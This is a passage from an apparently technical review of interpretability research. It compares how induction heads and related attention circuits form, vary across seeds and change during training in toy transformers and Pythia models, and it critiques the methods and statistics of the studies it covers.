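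Another experiment shows that layers from different networks can serve the same function without being interchangeable. The researchers trained networks from three seeds, froze the first layer of each, and trained a new second layer on top, always starting from the first seed's initial weights. The second layer learned much faster when the frozen layer also came from the first seed, even though all three first layers contained working previous-token heads. The heads wrote their information into different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer's initial weights were better suited to reading some directions than others. On Trott's axes, the circuits agreed in function and in how their parts connect but differed in configuration.

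When the task had only two labels in total, Singh and colleagues sometimes found a different mechanism that used "anti-induction" heads, which attend to the incorrect label. The network then copies both labels from the context and subtracts the incorrect one. This gives the right answer, but ranking heads by induction score would put the responsible head last. They did not see such heads emerge naturally with more labels, and they suggest that imperfect versions work less reliably in that case.

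The five-seed comparison supports the claim that the same mechanism recurs, but it does not include the spread of onset times, so it cannot be used to quantify how closely the seeds agree in timing.

### Two-layer models trained on text

A series of studies from the research group Timaeus trains a similar model on real text. This model also has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs, but it has about 3 million parameters and learns to predict every next token in part of the Pile, the text collection used for Pythia. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the model's training into stages using the local learning coefficient, an estimate of model complexity based on how much small random changes to the weights raise the loss. A plateau in this estimate marks the boundary between two stages.

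In the run they examined most closely, the model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common short phrases. Previous-token attention rose in two first-layer heads from step 6,500, and two second-layer induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Each step processed 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the induction heads formed between about 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens. That is earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in Olsson and colleagues' main argument, but it overlaps the 1 to 3 billion they give for their small models. The checkpoints were frequent enough to show that previous-token attention began to rise before the induction heads formed. Pythia's checkpoints may be too far apart to show this order.

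Hoogland and colleagues then computed the complexity curve for five seeds that differed in initial weights and batch order. The first four stages appeared in every seed, while the last part of training varied more. This is evidence of a common schedule for the model as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the heads, because the researchers compared seeds using the complexity curve and the loss, and took the detailed head measurements from one run. They do not claim that the developments they describe are universal.

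Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, looked at the heads directly. They added three runs to the original one and identified the type of each head. With layers numbered from 0, the four runs had these circuits:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | L0·H1, L0·H4 | L1·H6, L1·H7 |
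| 2 | L0·H1 | L1·H0 |
| 3 | L0·H4 | L1·H6 |
| 4 | L0·H0, L0·H3 | L1·H1, L1·H3 |

All four runs formed an induction circuit, but two of them used two induction heads and the other two used only one. Unlike differences in head numbering, this difference would remain if the heads were renumbered. In the original run, L1·H6 leans more than L1·H7 towards patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in computer code. A run with a single induction head cannot divide the work this way.

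Heads of the same type nevertheless developed in similar ways. Wang and colleagues estimated each head's complexity throughout training and grouped the heads of the original run by the shape of their curves. The same groups fitted the heads of the other three runs, with a few misclassifications. The way each type of head develops is therefore more consistent across seeds than the number of heads of that type. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible result with another method. They map how different kinds of text, including repeated sequences, depend on the 16 heads, and describe the maps of four seeds as very similar in overall structure and development.

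The two studies of complexity don't fully agree. Hoogland and colleagues found the third stage, in which the previous-token heads begin to form, in all five seeds, but Wang and colleagues report that some of their runs lack it. The stage boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat it has to be to count as a plateau, so a run can lack the third stage and still form previous-token heads. All four of Wang and colleagues' runs have at least one previous-token head.

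### Six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model

A larger experiment shows greater differences in where a circuit forms. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained an 8-layer model with 16 heads per layer on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, using six different seeds. The training text also included a retrieval task in which the model had to recall a secret codeword stated earlier in a passage, with other text in between. The model learned the task with all six seeds.

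This task resembles induction but is not the same. The model does have to look back and copy a token, but the words just before the codeword differ from those just before the answer, so matching the previous token is not enough. Xu used it because the model was too small for the standard induction test to be informative. The table lists the heads that Xu selected in each seed, by looking for heads whose output at the question began to vary with the content of the passage:

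| Seed | Selected heads (layers numbered from 0) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | L0·H3, L0·H6, L0·H14, L0·H15 | 4 |
| 271 | L6·H1, L6·H10, L7·H9, L7·H15 | 4 |
| 149 | L6·H2, L6·H5, L6·H6, L6·H7, L7·H13 | 5 |
| 256 | L5·H10, L6·H2, L6·H4, L7·H6, L7·H13 | 5 |
| 123 | L5·H5, L6·H5, L6·H11, L7·H2, L7·H4, L7·H13 | 6 |
| 314 | L5·H7, L5·H14, L5·H15, L7·H0, L7·H5 | 5 |

Chance is enough to explain the few head labels that recur across these seeds, though Xu describes the seeds as sharing heads. The 15 possible pairs of seeds have five matches in total, and 5.1 would be expected if each seed had its heads in the layers shown but with random head numbers.

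In five seeds the selected heads are in the last three layers, but in seed 42 they are all in the first. A first-layer head has no earlier head to build on, so it cannot carry out the second step of an induction circuit. It can probably still find the codeword, because all codewords come from a fixed list of 512 that a head can learn to recognise. Seed 42 may therefore have solved the task with a simpler mechanism that the other seeds relied on less.

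In ablations at step 4,000, removing all four heads of seed 42 lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing four other first-layer heads had no effect. Removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25. These losses total 0.37, about half of the 0.69 lost by removing all four together, so the heads are partly redundant, as in the labelling task.

The evidence for seed 271 is less clear. Removing its own four heads lowered accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27, but removing the heads with the same labels as seed 42's lowered it about as much, to 0.25. Xu concludes that both seeds use the same four first-layer heads and that seed 271 recruits additional ones in later layers. This is doubtful, because head numbers do not correspond between seeds. The control removed only heads from layers 6 and 7, not four other first-layer heads, so the result may only mean that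 this seed depends on its first layer in general. The result also contradicts a figure caption in the same paper, according to which heads from other seeds have no effect.

The exact head counts are less certain for seeds 271 and 149 than for seed 42, because the selected heads stand out much less and the counts depend more on the cut-off. Even so, small changes to the cut-off would not make the six circuits alike, because the lists of heads differ so much by layer. Xu gives detailed ablation results only for seeds 42 and 271. The paper also states one optimiser setting for seed 42 alone, although it elsewhere describes the settings as identical across seeds. If that setting did differ, it could have contributed to the unusual result.

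The seeds also differed in accuracy on harder examples with longer gaps and distracting words. Seed 271 reached 0.66, while seed 42 reached 0.33. Xu links the difference to seed 271's broader circuit. Two seeds are too few to establish that link, but they show that networks that successfully learn the training task can generalise differently.

### From toy tasks to language-model pretraining

In the labelling task, researchers can clamp one subcircuit, change the number of labels and retrain from new initial weights. This lets them test causes that they can only guess at from published checkpoints. A toy model can also be simple enough for mathematical proof. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weight space for a minimal task and a modified transformer. In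 their experiments, only three of these dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. This fits the idea that a few interacting quantities drive the sudden change, although the three dimensions need not correspond to Singh and colleagues' three subcircuits.

But induction is almost the only skill that helps with the labelling task. In ordinary text, a model can also lower its loss by learning common words, phrases and grammar, and heads that could perform induction are useful for these too. As a result, all eight second-layer heads in the labelling network became induction heads to some degree, compared with one or two of the eight in the two-layer language models, which have nearly the same design. The toy task therefore probably exaggerates how many spare induction heads a language model has and how easily another head can replace the leading one.

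The steady timing has better support from real text. Aoyama and colleagues trained language models with three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length, and the onset of induction heads varied little within each combination. The toy experiments suggest a plausible reason, which is that several heads can reduce the same loss and it matters little which of them develops faster. They do not show that this explanation holds in larger models, which have more layers and more functions competing for each head.

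These experiments also do not show whether a leading head keeps its role through a long training run. Singh and colleagues studied the subject partly because their earlier work had found that in-context learning can fade when training continues long enough, but they leave why it fades to future research.

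## Circuits in Pythia from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four tasks across Pythia's training checkpoints and model sizes. The checkpoints span enough training to show whether a head keeps its role after it has formed. Most circuit research examines a model at the end of pretraining, but developers often keep training the models they deploy, so Tigges and colleagues wanted to know whether a circuit analysis still holds after further training.

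"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" concludes that heads can gain and lose functions while the algorithm (the sequence of steps they carry out together) stays the same. It also reports similar algorithms and similar timing across model sizes. The conclusion about algorithms rests on a single task, in which induction heads carry out one of the steps.

### Four tasks and the search for circuits

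The researchers tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They searched for circuits at each of the 154 checkpoints only in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, because searching the two largest models would have taken too much compute.

| Task | Example | Expected answer | Score | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary, not John | Difference in logits | 70 |
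| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he, not she | Difference in logits | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 to 99, not 00 to 32 | Difference in probability | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, not is | Difference in probability | 200 |

Each example has a corrupted version that pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In the indirect-object example, the corrupted sentence ends with "Mary gave a drink to", which makes John the better answer.

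In this study, a circuit's nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and its edges carry the output of one node to a later one. To test a candidate circuit, the researchers run the model on the normal sentence but replace the activation of every edge outside the circuit with its activation from the corrupted sentence. If the model still gives the right answer, the circuit is faithful, meaning it is enough to produce the behaviour.

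Testing every edge separately at every checkpoint would take too long, so Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, a faster method that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if an edge carried its corrupted activation. A gradient describes the response to a very small change, so the method averages gradients taken at several points between the corrupted input and the normal one. The number of passes through the model doesn't grow with the model's size.

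Tigges and colleagues then built circuits from the edges with the highest estimated importance. Among circuits with up to 5% of the model's edges, they searched for the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the whole model's performance. At early checkpoints, the model can't yet do the task, so there is hardly any performance to keep, and they warn that circuits found there are generally not meaningful.

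### When the heads appear

In most models, induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' result. The models learn the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", appear at about the same time and support that task. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models improve on the task or just before. That range covers only about four saved checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 4,000.

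The curves behind these dates track functions such as induction rather than individual heads. Tigges and colleagues write that they scored every head in a function's circuit, summed the scores at each checkpoint, and normalised the sums across checkpoints. In a later passage, they write instead that they plotted only the highest-scoring head of each type. With either method, the curves hide changes in which heads perform the function. If one induction head lost half its score while another gained the same amount, the sum would stay level, and a curve of the highest score can switch from one head to another without a visible break.

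The curves count only heads in the circuit, so a head that already performs induction on random tokens adds nothing until the search includes it in the circuit for the task. The onset of a curve therefore shows when the task begins to rely on induction heads, which may be later than when the heads form.

Above a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. Models above 70 million parameters all learned the pronoun task at roughly the same rate, as did models above 160 million on the greater-than task. Tigges and colleagues found a similar limit in Pythia's results on four public question-answering benchmarks. They suggest that models cannot learn these tasks faster because the necessary heads do not appear any earlier in larger models. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not test it by delaying or speeding up the formation of any heads.

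### How induction heads help find the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, first worked out the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They assigned 26 attention heads to seven classes. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main steps are:

1. A previous-token head copies the identity of the first "John" to the next position, "went".
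2. At the second "John", induction heads therefore attend to "went". Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both types signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John". They pass this signal to the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
4. The name-mover heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

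On its own, an induction head would use the second "John" to predict "went". In this circuit, later heads use its output mainly as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Changing the position that the output pointed to had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. They did not work out how the heads encode the position. An induction score on random tokens can identify these heads, but it does not show that the model uses them this way.

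Pythia's circuit is similar to GPT-2's, with one important difference in its copy-suppression heads. These heads attend to earlier words and lower the probability of a word that the model already predicts strongly. In GPT-2 they hurt performance by lowering the probability of the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by lowering the probability of the repeated name.

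Dahiya and Blondin (2026) independently support this in *Copying Before Suppression*. They replaced the output of each head in the fully trained 160M, 410M and 1B models with its average and selected the head whose replacement did the most damage. In all three models, that head attends to the second mention of the repeated name and directly lowers the name's logit.

### Heads that change within Pythia-160M

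Tigges and colleagues looked at individual heads most closely in Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each function, they plotted up to five of the highest-scoring heads. L4·H6 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that function at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The main successor head, L5·H9, weakened towards the end of training as L11·H0 became a stronger successor head.

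L4·H6 kept its function for about a dozen checkpoints, so a single noisy measurement cannot explain its rise and fall. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for 10 billion tokens, and the change in L4·H6 came well after that point.

Some of the abruptness may come from how the copy score is calculated. The researchers apply a head's OV circuit to a name and check whether that name is among the five tokens whose logits rise most. A name that slips from fifth to sixth place counts as a failure, so a gradual weakening could look sudden if it affected many names at once. The score also assumes that the head attends fully to the name, so a fall means that the head has stopped copying names, whether or not it still attends to them.

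Behaviour stayed stable through these changes, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair, in which other components make up for a damaged one, may help explain why. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that removing all the name-mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. But they removed working heads from a fully trained model, whereas the heads in Pythia-160M changed during training. It isn't clear whether a new head took over because the old one had faded, or the old one faded because it was no longer needed.

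None of the three heads that Tigges and colleagues single out is an induction head. These heads show that turnover occurs in circuits that include induction heads, but they are only indirect evidence about turnover among the induction heads themselves. Xu later measured that turnover in models of about one billion parameters.

### Testing the algorithm with path patching

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, a technique from Wang and colleagues' study. Path patching measures how much one head affects the output through a chosen set of later components, called receivers. For example, an S-inhibition head could affect the answer through the name-mover heads or by some other route. To isolate the first route, the researcher:

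1. runs the model on the original sentence and on an altered version, and records the activations from both;
2. runs the original sentence again with the S-inhibition head's output taken from the altered version and all other heads fixed at their original outputs, and records what now reaches the name-mover heads;
3. runs the original sentence once more, substitutes only those recorded activations at the name-mover heads, and lets the later layers respond.

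The change in the logit difference measures the head's effect through the name-mover heads. Repeating this measurement for every earlier head shows which ones the name-mover heads depend on.

Tigges and colleagues first identified the circuit of Pythia-160M at the end of training. For each of its three main steps, they then calculated how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type:

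share = Σ |effect of heads of the expected type| / Σ |effect of all heads|

Suppose two S-inhibition heads have effects of −0.8 and −0.6 on the logit difference through the name-mover heads, and four other heads have effects of −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.1. The S-inhibition heads' share of the total absolute effect is then 1.4 / 2.0, or 70%. This share would fall if some of their effect shifted to heads of an unknown type.

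| Receivers | Expected heads | Share after the circuit has formed |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | Above 70% |
| Name-mover heads | S-inhibition heads | Mostly above 50% |
| S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Mostly above 50% |

The researchers calculated these shares at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. They left out Pythia-70M because it does not learn the task. In every model the shares stayed fairly level, even when individual heads changed function.

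This is good evidence that heads can be replaced without changing the general structure of the circuit. Tigges and colleagues classify the heads anew at each checkpoint, so the share stays the same when one name-mover head replaces another, but it would fall if a new kind of mechanism appeared. However, this evidence covers only the indirect-object task. L11·H0 replaced L5·H9 in the greater-than task, and the researchers did not measure that task's algorithm over time.

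The shares can also stay the same through some changes that could reasonably count as a new algorithm. The first share combines name-mover heads with copy-suppression heads, so it could stay at 70% while the model shifted from copying the correct name to suppressing the wrong one. The third combines induction heads with duplicate-token heads, so it might not change even if a model stopped using induction heads and relied on duplicate-token heads instead. A separate share for induction heads would have been more informative about the consistency of induction circuits.

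The tests for head types are also fairly easy to pass. A head needs a copy score of only 10% to count as a name-mover head, while all three name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small score above 95%. Induction and duplicate-token heads need only an above-average score, although Tigges and colleagues also inspected their attention patterns by hand. They say the 10% threshold still selected a small set of heads with most of the direct effect on the output, which makes the first share more convincing. A comparison with randomly chosen heads would have shown how high 50% is for the other two shares.

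### Before the circuit has formed

The shares are measured only once all the expected types of head are present, so they cannot show that the algorithm was the same from the start. Dahiya and Blondin found that it was different earlier. Early in training, Pythia models go through a period in which they give the repeated name a higher probability than the correct one. Pythia-160M does worst at step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens, when it gives the correct name the higher probability in only 32% of sentences. Its loss on ordinary text keeps falling throughout this period.

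Dahiya and Blondin traced the error to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced those heads' outputs with average outputs from sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference improved. L8·H9, the head that later does most to suppress the repeated name, put less than 1% of its attention on the second mention of that name at step 2,000, but 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end of training. Giving the step-2,000 model the final weights for this head alone raised accuracy from 32% to 69%.

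They also replaced the model's internal state at the second mention with the state from a sentence that had a different name there. This raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20 at step 2,000, but lowered it from 3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training. The state at that position therefore went from causing errors to being necessary for the right answer. Substituting random vectors had almost the same effect, so the experiment shows where this change happens but not exactly what information the state contains.

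L8·H9 also contrasts with L4·H6. By step 3,000, its attention to the second mention was already nearly the same as in the finished model, so at least one important head seems to have taken on its role early and still had it at the end.

### Overlap between circuits and their size

Tigges and colleagues also used Jaccard similarity to compare the nodes in circuits from different checkpoints. They smoothed the results by combining each similarity value with earlier ones. Larger models tended to have higher similarity and fewer abrupt changes, while similarity fluctuated more in the 70M and 160M models. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

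They then compared each circuit with the one at the final checkpoint, without the smoothing. These curves fluctuated more but rose over time, which the researchers take as a sign that the circuits gradually approach their final form. Some rise is expected even if circuits change at a constant rate, because circuits at later checkpoints have less time left to change.

The greater stability of larger models is also hard to judge without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random circuits that each contain a fraction p of a model's nodes have an expected similarity of about p / (2 − p), which is 0.11 when p is 0.2 and 0.33 when p is 0.5. Tigges and colleagues do not correct for this, so a model whose circuits contain a larger fraction of its nodes would look more stable.

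Some of the change between checkpoints may come from EAP-IG rather than from the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that the method finds significantly different circuits in the same model when given new examples from the same distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) explains that small fluctuations in the importance scores become structural differences when the method must include or exclude each edge. It suggests that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core. Tigges and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a weighted comparison of edges produced smoother curves than the simple comparison of nodes.

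The circuit found also depends on the method used. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with a slower method, ACDC, on a different task in Pythia. The Jaccard similarity between the two methods' edges was 0.60 at 70 million parameters but 0.28 at 1.4 billion. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges as ACDC's kept only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. Tigges and colleagues avoided such weak circuits by requiring each circuit to keep 80% of the model's performance, but their circuits may contain many edges that a more accurate method would leave out. Their Jaccard curves are therefore weaker evidence of turnover than the scores of individual heads in Pythia-160M.

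Circuit size, measured as the number of nodes averaged over checkpoints, tended to increase with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for both the indirect object and subject-verb agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that more heads share the same role in larger models. However, each correlation covers only six model sizes, so only the greater-than result is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.81.

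Parameter count is also a poor guide to how many heads a circuit could include. The 1B model has 128 heads, while the 160M model has 144 and the 410M model has 384. A correlation with the number of available heads would have been easier to interpret, though not necessarily stronger.

### Differences between sizes, and the limits of one run

Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, but the circuits of some larger models include them. Tigges and colleagues treat this as a small difference within a similar overall structure. It matters more for the study of induction, because duplicate-token heads can also detect the repeated name. Pythia-160M, the smallest model that learns the task, has to detect it with induction heads, while larger models can probably rely on them less. Researchers who study only the small model could overestimate the importance of induction heads in a larger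 one.

The timing also has an exception on the indirect-object task, where models between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest and the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the rate of Pythia-160M. The study has no circuits for the two largest models, so it cannot show which heads developed late. Dahiya and Blondin did intervene in both models, replacing the state at the second mention of the repeated name. As in the smaller models, this helped when their performance was lowest and harmed it at the end of training. This suggests that the largest models also come to depend on information at that position, but not that they use the same heads to process it.

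Each size was trained only once, so the slower learning at 6.9B and 12B could be due to scale or to chance differences in initialisation. The lack of duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M could likewise be due to size or chance. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often they are useful, which would explain similar timing in models trained on the same data. The timing could also be similar because the Pythia models see that data in the same order.

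Dahiya and Blondin examined nine more Pythia-160M runs with different seeds. In every run, they found the early preference for the repeated name, which appears before the circuit works, with an average accuracy of 28% at the lowest point. They did not calculate Tigges and colleagues' path-patching shares in these runs, so it is still unknown whether the later algorithm is as stable in other seeds.

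Dahiya and Blondin also found the same order of development outside Pythia, in two GPT-2 runs from Stanford's Mistral project. Information about the repetition was harmful at step 1,500 and useful at the end of training, and the heads that later suppress the repeated name had almost no effect at first. OLMo-1B showed a similar reversal at the second mention. They do not claim that these models share Pythia's circuit, and copy suppression has opposite effects in GPT-2 small and Pythia, which is a reason for caution.

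The tasks may favour agreement. All four are short and have one clearly preferred type of answer, and models with 160 million parameters or more reach about the same performance. There may be few ways for a transformer to solve them. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that trends would differ on harder tasks, which small models cannot solve and which allow more solutions.

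## Induction heads that later take on another function in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues saw turnover in heads other than induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed induction heads through training and found that some lose much of their induction score as they become function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

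The study mainly tests which kind of head drives few-shot learning, or learning from such examples. It compares both kinds in 12 fully trained models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The training analysis covers only the Pythia models, in the versions trained on deduplicated data.

### The function-vector score

Suppose a prompt contains "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and eight more such pairs, then ends with "Peru:". Induction on "Peru" cannot produce "Lima" because "Peru" has not appeared earlier in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to name capitals. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had earlier found that a single vector can represent such a task. Adding the vector to a model's internal state makes it perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

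To find the heads that carry this information, Yin and Steinhardt use Todd and colleagues' procedure:

1. Run the model on normal prompts for one task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and record the probability of the correct final answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record the new probability.

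score = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer)

If the replacement raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.10 to 0.13, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. A head's final score is its average over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. The best heads reach only about 0.05 in Pythia-6.9B and about 0.12 in Pythia-1B. Averaging favours heads that contribute to many tasks, since a head that added 0.37 on one task and nothing on the other 36 would score only 0.01.

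The induction score in this study is the usual attention score, computed on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. The function-vector score measures how a head's output affects the model's answer, so it also depends on the rest of the network. It stays near zero if later layers can't yet use the head's output, even if the head already encodes the task.

### Two overlapping kinds of head

For each score, the researchers take the top 2% of a model's heads as the representative set. In the smaller models that is very few heads. The table gives 2% of each total, rounded, and the p-value of a test for whether the two kinds of head lie in different layers:

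| Pythia model | Heads in total | Heads in the top 2% | p-value, difference in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 48 | 1 | – |
| 160M | 144 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 410M | 384 | 8 | 0.05 |
| 1B | 128 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 1.4B | 384 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 20 | 0.68 |

Yin and Steinhardt write that function-vector heads lie slightly deeper than induction heads. The p-values support this only weakly, and not at all in the largest Pythia model.

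In seven of the 12 models the two sets share no heads, and in the other five they share 5–15%. The researchers conclude that the two kinds are mostly distinct, which is reasonable for the larger models, although even 5% is more than the 2% expected by chance. In a model with three heads on each list, one shared head would be a 33% overlap, so finding none is weak evidence that the two kinds are distinct.

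The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score. This matters for the ablations because a head at the 92nd percentile is outside the top 2% but inside the top 10%.

### The order of appearance

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model and plotted the mean score of the top 2% of heads. Induction scores rise sharply at about step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and then level off or decline slightly. Function-vector scores rise at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and keep growing until training ends at step 143,000. They describe this order as consistent across all seven sizes.

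The first date agrees with Tigges and colleagues' result for induction heads. The second date is less precise because the study uses only eight of Pythia's many checkpoints and doesn't list them in its text. Function-vector scores also grow gradually, so the second date depends on the threshold.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers reselected the top 2% at each checkpoint. If they did, their averages could hide turnover among the heads, just as Tigges and colleagues' curves could.

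### Heads that change function

The stronger evidence on turnover comes from tracking individual heads' scores over training. In Pythia-6.9B, L8·H17 develops a high induction score early in training, and the score falls as its function-vector score rises. Yin and Steinhardt report that many of the eventual function-vector heads follow the same pattern. Early in training, their induction scores are comparable to those of the heads that specialise in induction and rise at about the same time.

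The paper does not count these heads. Its abstract says that "many" function-vector heads start as induction heads, its introduction says that many induction heads become function-vector heads, and its table of findings says only "some". The first claim is about a share of function-vector heads, and the second is about a share of induction heads. If 10 of the 20 function-vector heads in Pythia-6.9B had once performed induction, they would be half of the function-vector heads but could be a small share of the heads that performed induction at step 1,000.

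The study can't show that share, because it appears to follow only the heads with the highest scores at the end of training. A head that performed induction early and then became an attention sink, for instance, would be on neither list. The plots show what some function-vector heads did earlier in training, but not what happened to the early induction heads as a group.

Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the opposite direction. The heads that rank as induction heads at the end of training had low function-vector scores throughout. This asymmetry is real, but the comparison is uneven because induction scores are high from step 1,000, whereas a head could lose the function-vector role only at checkpoints after step 16,000.

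The evidence that heads change function is strongest in Pythia's 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models. The top 2% of heads is only one head in the 70M model and about three in each of the 160M and 1B models. Function-vector scores in the 70M model are so low that the researchers suggest it may be too small for function-vector heads to emerge. A function vector built from the top heads restored accuracy on shuffled prompts in most of the models, but not in the 2.8B model. The researchers suspect this may be because that model's heads have 80 dimensions instead of 128.

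### Ablations on few-shot tasks

To compare how much each kind of head matters, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in each fully trained model, in order of one score or the other, by replacing each head's output with its average. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to compute the scores.

Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, and removing induction heads lowered it more than removing random heads. But the top 10% of heads by induction score in Pythia-6.9B is about 100 heads, which can include many of the 20 leading function-vector heads. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations, this time leaving in place any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other kind. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction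 heads then lowered accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In Pythia-70M, removing either kind had similar effects.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* had reached a different conclusion about Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. It reported that ablating a few induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance, and removed most of the benefit of examples on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such effects to heads that score highly on both measures. Their controlled ablations make this plausible, but they did not test those two models. Recognising abstract patterns may also depend more on literal matching than their tasks do.

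Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the controlled ablations on three new 3-billion-parameter models. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one applied a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads. At larger ablation fractions, though, induction heads mattered more for few-shot performance in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

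### Induction onset and in-context learning

The results differ again for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token. In the models with more than 345 million parameters that Yin and Steinhardt studied, removing induction heads reduced this drop more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

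Kapl and colleagues show why the two measures can give different results. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level, whereas the increase from removing induction heads grew with position. If an ablation adds 0.3 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference between their losses stays the same even though the model predicts both tokens worse. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for predicting late tokens as well.

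The onset of induction heads is therefore a reasonable marker for the growth in Olsson and colleagues' score, but not for few-shot learning as a whole. It is still relevant to few-shot learning, because in every Pythia model few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before step 16,000, and then kept rising. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may supply the first gains and function-vector heads the later ones. Their ablations can't confirm that induction heads supply the first gains, because they removed heads only from fully trained models. Ablating the induction heads at an early checkpoint, such as step 4,000, would test this directly.

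Some early gains may come from repeating an answer seen in the prompt, which is often right when a task has only a few possible answers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found an order compatible with this in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The models already copied repeated labels at the first checkpoints examined, at 21 and 42 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a label based on the query's class appeared last. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance on that task throughout, so the order remains untested in Pythia.

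### Replacement, combination or generalisation

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the heads that change, and favour the one in which induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism. In this account, a head learns induction first because it is simpler, then stops performing it as the more effective function-vector mechanism develops. This fits the evidence that induction heads appear first and that function-vector heads don't turn into induction heads, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that had low induction scores throughout training. They propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

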